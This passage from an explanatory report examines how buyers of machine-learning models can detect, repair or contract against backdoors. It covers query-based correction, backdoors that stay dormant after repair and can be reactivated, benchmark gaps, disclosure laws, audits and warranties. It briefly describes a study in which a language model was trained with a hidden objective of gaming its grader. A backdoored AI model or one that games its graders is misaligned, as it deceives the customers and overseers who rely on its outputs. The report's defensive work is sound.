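Goldwasser and colleagues, who invented the story of Eve and the IRS, reply that a customer may not need to detect a backdoor. They adapt an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 25, the user draws a random number, say 58, and asks for three other results:

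- 37 + 58 = 95
- 25 − 58 = 67 (that is, −33 + 100)
- 95 + 67 = 62 (that is, 162 − 100)

The program never receives the question 37 + 25, so an error planted there does no harm. An attempt can still get a wrong answer to another question, so the user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

A similar trick works on a model whose task is regular enough. Suppose the IRS also buys a model that predicts how much tax a person owes, and the true amount is close to a linear function of the entries in the filing. Eve's backdoor makes the model predict $0 for one filing. The IRS draws two random filings that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, at distances of 3 and 5 units from it. The model predicts $26,000 and $30,000 for them. The prediction rises by $2,000 per unit, so it should be $20,000 for the suspicious filing. The IRS uses that figure instead of the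 model's own prediction for that filing. It repeats the procedure with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted predictions do not matter.

Drawing the pairs is the hard part, because each filing, considered on its own, has to be a random draw from all possible filings. Eve cannot corrupt many of those without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Randomised smoothing, an older defence, instead tests the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, and Eve can corrupt all of those nearby inputs while barely lowering the model's accuracy.

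Extrapolating also magnifies small errors. In the example, an error of $100 in each prediction can become an error of $400. Under the general guarantee, errors can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of fields. With 50 fields, that factor is 1,000, so guaranteeing a result within $1,000 of the right amount requires a model that is almost always within $1. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomial functions, where errors can grow much faster.

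Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when the inputs are yes/no values and the labels depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The customer queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then uses its own labelled examples to estimate how much each one matters, so Eve has no control over those estimates.

This guarantees that the answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model Eve supplied, so she gains almost nothing by choosing a malicious one. The answers for some filings may still be wrong.

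### Why the assumptions matter without data

The methods for linear and polynomial functions need only query access and no examples, so in theory they are ideal for an API customer without data. However, their proofs rely on assumptions about the task instead of assumptions about the model, and a customer without data has trouble checking those assumptions.

The proofs assume that the customer knows how inputs are distributed, and that all inputs within some region are equally likely. Real tax filings, however, cluster around common incomes. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels, so a customer who draws pixels at random gets noise. Eve's model can be accurate on photographs but arbitrary on noise, which would make its answers to these random queries useless.

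The guarantee also requires the true labels to be close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a few strong patterns. An X-ray diagnosis, for example, is probably not a linear function of the pixels. A customer can sometimes test this requirement with a few random labelled samples. Otherwise the customer has to assume it is met, and the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is false.

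Finally, the supplied model has to be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues do not count this as an assumption, because a customer can easily check it with random labelled examples. The number required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error rate, so for 5% it is some multiple of 400. A clinic with four cases a year would not have enough examples to run even this check.

Even a better method of this kind would need assumptions about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for arbitrary data, cleaning a model through queries is no more efficient, up to constant factors, than training a new one from labelled samples. If the labels follow no pattern at all, knowing the right answers to 1,000 inputs does not help predict the next one. A customer with enough labelled data to train its own model has little reason to buy Eve's. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary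 evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

### Dormant backdoors in repaired models

Practical repairs lack such guarantees. Researchers usually judge them by the attack success rate (ASR) of the original trigger. In 2024, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* reported that the original backdoor remains dormant in models after standard repairs, and that an attacker can reactivate it even with only query access. A low ASR therefore shows that one version of the trigger has stopped working, but the backdoor may still be in the model.

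Data-free repairs can have this weakness too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes tests on a model that answers questions about pictures. After a repair with fine-pruning or CLP, the data-free pruning method, a small amount of new poisoning brought the backdoor back. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a repair with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

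Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found the same problem in LoRA adapters for language models. After several repairs that edit the weights, including fine-pruning and ANP, the model quickly relearned the backdoor from a few poisoned examples. But a clean base model also learned the backdoor after two passes over the same examples, so relearning alone does not prove that something survived the repair. The evidence for survival is that the repaired models relearned the backdoor faster than a clean model learned it.

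Fu and Gao's stronger repair also removes the part of the adapter that responds to the trigger and replaces it with harmless weight changes from a reference adapter. In tests on small models, the backdoor's attack success rate stayed near zero after the first pass and reached about 43% after the second, compared with 100% for the older repairs. This method needs the clean base model and a few clean instructions.

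Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, calling removal complete only if no effect of the backdoor remains and the model performs its ordinary task about as well as a clean one. They argue that the repair should train on examples that closely resemble the attacker's but interfere little with the ordinary task. Three leading repairs failed the researchers' reactivation tests, with the ASR rising above 80% in most cases. Their method, BI-BAU, kept the ASR to about 12% on average but needs a small set of clean labelled examples.

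A repaired model may relearn its backdoor if the customer fine-tunes it on outside data. Leaving the weights unchanged avoids that risk, but an attacker could still try altered versions of the trigger. Xu and colleagues found with a retriever that removing a planted test backdoor does not prove that the original is gone.

### What published tests leave out

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 defence papers suggests that such gaps are common. The papers date from 2018 to 2025, and almost all come from nine leading conferences.

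- About 73% tested their defence on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K.
- About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.
- Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

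The last omission can hide a large loss of accuracy. Abad and colleagues applied defences to unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models. Average clean accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. It was 82.4% after BadExpert, which preserves accuracy but often leaves the backdoor working.

The review also ran defences ten times in an identical setting. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half. A good result reported from a single run may therefore be luck. The review's tests may be too harsh because they used each defence's default settings. They also cover only images, and they assume that the defender holds clean data, which makes them indirect evidence about data-free methods.

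By this standard, HTell's tests were better than most because they covered false positives, run time and an attacker who knew about the detector. The tests of OTBR, the data-free repair method, included no such attacker.

### What does a repair cost a clean model?

Papers usually measure the harm a repair does by the drop in a backdoored model's clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this drop combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the repair would have on any model. They propose training a twin model with the same recipe and random seed but essentially no poison, then applying the same repair to it. The accuracy the twin loses is the tare, named after the weight of an empty container.

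The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for BadNets models on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

By the usual measure, fine-pruning is free. It still takes a point from a clean model, and SAU and I-BAU do more damage to the twin than to the backdoored model. The right-hand column matters more to a customer who purifies every model without auditing it first. If a share p of models has a backdoor, the expected loss is

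(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a backdoored model

With one backdoored model in 1,000, this is practically the same as the loss on a clean model, or 5.70 points for I-BAU.

The figure for ANP is better than a customer should expect, because the benchmark chooses how many neurons to delete by measuring the ASR, which a customer cannot do without the trigger. Under a rule that ignores the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. On a model without a backdoor, fine-pruning caused a loss of 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 with all of it.

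Xu, Xu and Zhu also found that some repairs appeared to preserve accuracy only because of a configuration error. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, the size of the training steps never falls as it should, so the models are undertrained before any repair. Fine-tuning then finishes their training and seems to improve them. Correcting the setting for WaNet turned an average gain of 1.84 points on the twins into a loss of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers the team read in full, two had relied on these cases to claim that their method doesn't reduce accuracy.

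TARE measures only the performance loss from a repair. It does not show whether the backdoor is gone, or how much of the loss comes from removing it. The experiments cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the repairs in the table all use data. A customer cannot train a twin without the supplier's training data and recipe. A variant, TARE-Z, replaces the twin with an independently trained clean model that has the same design and recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, its average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points. A hub could keep such models for popular designs, but this would not help a clinic whose model has an unusual design.

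### What the customer can measure after a repair

A customer without labelled examples can still compare the repaired model with the original. Suppose the Warsaw clinic runs both on the next 1,000 X-rays that arrive, and they disagree on 30. The repaired model's accuracy on the 1,000 X-rays can be at most 3 percentage points lower than the original's, because accuracy can change only where an answer changes. Random noise is a poor substitute for the X-rays, since two models that agree on noise can still disagree on patients' X-rays.

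The 30 disagreements are also worth having a doctor review. If the repair worked and one of the X-rays contains the trigger, the two models will usually disagree on it. Keeping the original model running for comparison could therefore expose an attack that no scan of the model had found.

The clinic can also rerun a detector, but a repair can remove the sign it detects and leave the backdoor working. HTell examines the head, so after a repair that changes only the head, a flagged model might pass while its backbone still responds to the trigger. For a language model, a customer whose scanner has recovered a trigger can measure how often that trigger works before and after the repair. The result applies to the recovered trigger and perhaps to close variants.

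The customer still cannot measure the ASR without the trigger, so they cannot tell a successful repair from one that did nothing. Agreement between the original and repaired models does not measure the accuracy of either. If the original was right for only 70% of the clinic's patients, a repaired model that always agrees with it is also right for 70%, and the clinic will not find out until a doctor labels some of the X-rays.

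## What can the customer ask of the supplier instead?

A supplier knows things about its model that no scan can reliably recover, such as where the training data came from and who prepared it. A customer who can't get the data can still ask for that information, evidence that it is true, and compensation if it turns out to be false.

| What the supplier provides | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
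|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | The broad sources, the rough size and any base model | Whether any document contains poison |
| Signed model file | That nobody has changed the file since the signing | Whether the training was clean |
| Bill of materials | Which base model, datasets and software the supplier declares | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Proof of training data | That the declared data produced these weights | Whether the declared data contains poison |
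| Supervised audit | What an outsider found in the data or weights | What the auditor missed, and whether customers get the same model |
| Warranty | Who pays if something goes wrong | Whether the model has a backdoor |

### Public summaries in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of any new general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule also covers open-source models, but not Eve's fraud classifier or the Warsaw clinic's lung classifier, because neither is a general-purpose model.

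The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form. Its first part identifies the provider, the model and any general-purpose model that the provider modified to make it. It also gives the amount of data in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second part covers the sources, in varying detail:

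- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that exceeds 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the provider has licences, and for which types of data.
- **Scraped websites:** the crawler's name, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- **User data and synthetic data:** the services that collected the first and the models that generated the second.

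The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The form has no question about poisoned data. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works.

This form can miss a dataset large enough to plant a backdoor. A supplier can leave a public dataset unnamed if it makes up just under 3% of the total, which is roughly 19,000 times the share of poisoned text that was enough to compromise the largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

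OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. Where the form requires domain names, OpenAI gives only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services.

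If a bank that uses GPT-6 Astra suspects that a certain phrase is a trigger, it could search Common Crawl for the phrase. But it wouldn't know which snapshots OpenAI used or which pages remained after filtering, so neither a match nor an empty result would show whether the phrase is a trigger. A summary also doesn't help customers who have a model's weights and want to repair it. Fine-tuning requires actual examples, such as the 200 instructions with answers in Li and Kim's method, and a list of source types doesn't include any.

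The line naming the base model is probably the most useful to an auditor, because Khilar's detector and the ProtoPurify repair both need that model. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model has to name the original, but it has to summarise only the data it added. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the rule requiring summaries took effect. The paper also provides 242 checks of a summary's quality. An outsider can use them to find gaps and contradictions, but can't compare the summary with the dataset itself.

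### Documentation for companies that build on a model

A provider owes more to companies that build products on its model. Article 53(1)(b) requires it to give documentation to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). A bank that builds its own contract-checking system on a language model probably qualifies, but a bank whose staff only use a finished chatbot probably does not. The article exempts most free and open-source models from this duty, so a customer who downloads one may get only the public summary.

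The documentation must cover the training data's type, provenance and curation methods, according to Annex XII as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A customer could reasonably ask whether "curation" included a search for poisoned data. But the provider can protect its trade secrets and has no duty to hand over the data.

The AI Office and national authorities can request more detailed documentation. Under Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this version also covers the number of data points and how the provider obtained and selected them. Customers have no right to see it.

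### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that the public can use, including systems released as far back as 2022. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code lists twelve items for developers to post on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and why. The item on cleaning is the closest to a question about poisoning, but a developer could plausibly answer "we filtered the data for quality" without mentioning poisoning. The law also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it.

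The first disclosures under the law were vague. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, without details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives one general account for all the company's systems, so a customer can't tell which sources went into which model.

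xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is challenging even this much disclosure in court. It argues that the law compels speech and threatens its trade secrets, since a partial account of its sources could still show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the information helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A district judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force in the meantime.

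### What developers actually disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be because the team made several indicators stricter. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

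Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM a score of 95, but xAI and Midjourney only 14 each. Companies that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open about the data. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes which other models it derives from.

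Suppliers that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than the rest, earning about five times as many points on the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers may be asking harder questions, or these companies may have less to hide from competitors. A customer with a choice of suppliers can use the Index to find one that discloses more.

The indicators also make a good questionnaire for the supplier. One covers whether any third party has direct access to the training data, and others cover change logs and the quantisation of the model that customers receive. A high score shows that a company disclosed something, but the Index does not include tests for backdoors.

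### Signed files and bills of materials

A digital signature lets the customer detect changes made to a model file on its way from the supplier. The supplier computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single bit, and signs a list of the hashes with a secret key. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue that year.

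A signature shows who signed a model file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not how the model was trained. The signature check fails if someone breaks into a hub and swaps the IRS's classifier for another, but it succeeds if Eve signs a model that already contains her backdoor. The signature should cover the chat template as well as the weights, since Düzgün found hidden instructions in templates.

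Signatures make audits more useful, because an auditor can report the hash of the model it examined and every customer can check that they have the same one. A repair changes the weights, so the supplier's signature no longer matches and the customer has to sign the repaired version.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful after researchers find a poisoned dataset or base model, because a hospital with bills of materials for its 40 models can search the lists in minutes instead of writing to 40 suppliers. Users of the 24 models descended from the flagged sentiment classifier on Hugging Face could have traced the flaw if those models had come with such lists.

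But the supplier writes the list and may not know the whole history of its base model. Eve could also falsify the list, and her signature would prove only that she signed it.

### Proving which data trained a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a supplier's account of its training. As with OLMo, a verifier repeats the training between some of the saved sets of weights and compares the results. The verifier also checks whether each saved model does unusually well on the data it supposedly just saw, because models briefly overfit to recent examples. A supplier that invented part of its record would find that pattern hard to fake.

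For backdoors, this has three weaknesses. The verifier has to see the data, so the check only works if the supplier trusts the verifier. Sampling can also miss a short burst of poisoning. If a run has 1,000 intervals and Eve misreports one, a verifier who repeats 50 of them has a 5% chance of including that one. The overfitting test is little help here, because it shows whether the model was trained on the declared data, not whether it was also trained on a few extra documents. Finally, even an accurate record can describe training on poisoned data.

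Cryptography could solve the first problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Kaizen, a 2024 system that applies this to neural network training, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. At that rate, one pass through CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps, or about a month, and training usually takes many passes. The method is not yet feasible for large language models.

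In a less demanding version that is available now, the supplier hashes its training set before delivery and gives the customer only the hash. If someone discovers a trigger two years later, the supplier can't secretly remove the incriminating documents before an investigator searches the data. But the supplier could have hashed a false dataset at the start, and it has to keep the data, which privacy or copyright law may not allow.

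### Letting an auditor in

An independent auditor can examine the data or weights on the supplier's premises, so that the customer learns the result without receiving either. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need this kind of access. Queries alone are a poor guide to how a model behaves on untested inputs, and they give little help in tracing a fault to its cause. With the weights, an auditor can run stronger attacks, inspect the activations and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

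An experiment at Anthropic supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only API access and failed. Four teams are a small sample, and a secret trigger, which this model didn't have, would have made the search harder. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights or the data contributed.

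Developers object that weights could leak, that auditors would learn trade secrets, and that supervising auditors takes staff time. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection with what they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run programs on the weights but can't copy them. The same arrangement works for data. The supplier loads everything onto a locked machine, the auditor sends in programs, and a reviewer releases only the agreed results. Keeping the data on the supplier's premises also avoids most of the copying and sharing that make privacy and copyright law an obstacle.

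Such arrangements exist, but few go this far. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR about four weeks of access, including the model's written reasoning, and answered questions about its training. METR was looking for dangerous capabilities rather than backdoors, it did not receive the weights or the training data, and OpenAI had to approve its report. The best precedent for inspecting the data itself comes from a lawsuit. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect training data on a secure computer without an internet connection, which shows that secure inspection is feasible.

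The auditor also has to confirm that it has been given the weights customers use and the data used to train them. It can compare the hash of the weights with that of the signed file customers receive. API customers don't receive a file, so for a hosted model someone also has to check what the provider's servers run. Showing that the weights were trained on the data requires a proof of training data, which has the limits described above.

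A full audit would cost a small clinic more than its classifier is worth. But one audit can serve every customer who has the same file, so a hospital association or a model hub could pay for it. If the supplier pays, customers should ask who chose the auditor and whether the supplier could edit the findings.

### The gap in the standards

No general standard gives customers a right to check which model they are using. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations in a November 2026 survey, including the EU's AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the OWASP list of risks for language model applications. Several cover malicious components in the supply chain, but none requires suppliers to let customers verify which model answered a request or how many tokens it used.

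The AI Act addresses poisoning elsewhere. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. Both duties fall on the provider, so they offer little assurance to a customer who suspects the provider.

Verification technology is partly ready. With TOPLOC, a provider attaches a compact record of the model's activations to each answer, and anyone with the weights can check it. CoIn lets customers check the number of hidden reasoning tokens on their bill, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it cannot confirm that the contracted model produced them. Both systems need the provider's cooperation. Customers can run statistical tests on an API without permission, but any stronger checks have to be written into the contract.

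### Contract terms

The customer can ask the supplier to warrant a measurable limit on the model's behavior. A warranty that the model "contains no backdoor" is hard to enforce, because the two sides can argue about what counts as one. Suppose Eve's classifier normally passes 10% of fraudulent filings. She could warrant that no change in the spelling of an address raises that share above 15%. If the IRS later finds that the spelling "E 64 st" raises it to 98%, Eve has clearly breached the warranty, and any expert can repeat the test.

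Two common clauses can remove most of a warranty's value. One limits the promise to what the supplier knows, which excludes poison that an outsider planted without the supplier noticing. The other caps liability, often at a year's fees. If the IRS pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million in tax revenue, such a cap leaves it with 96% of the loss.

The customer also needs notice of changes to the model, since an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. The contract should define quantisation, further fine-tuning and new built-in instructions as changes, and require the supplier to keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one. For downloaded weights, the supplier can identify each version by its hash.

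Logs are most useful after someone discovers a trigger. If the IRS learns of the "E 64 st" trigger, it can search its own records for earlier filings with that spelling and send them to human auditors. An API customer can also save its requests and answers, but only the provider knows which version and settings produced each answer. The contract can require the provider to record these details and hand them over on request. A dishonest provider could falsify these records, but it would have to keep them consistent with whatever the customer saved.

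Exit rights let a customer stop using a suspect model without interrupting its work. They can include a refund, help with moving to another supplier, and a transition period. If only the supplier can run the model, a third party can hold the weights and training records in escrow and release them if the supplier closes or refuses an investigation. Customers of ROSS would have needed something like this when the company shut down in 2021. The contract should also let the customer inspect and repair the weights, since a supplier's standard terms may forbid it.

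Few API subscribers can negotiate any of this, but some can rely on the law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires their contracts for technology services that support critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period. A bank that relies on a hosted model for loan decisions can therefore tell the provider that it cannot legally sign a contract without these terms.
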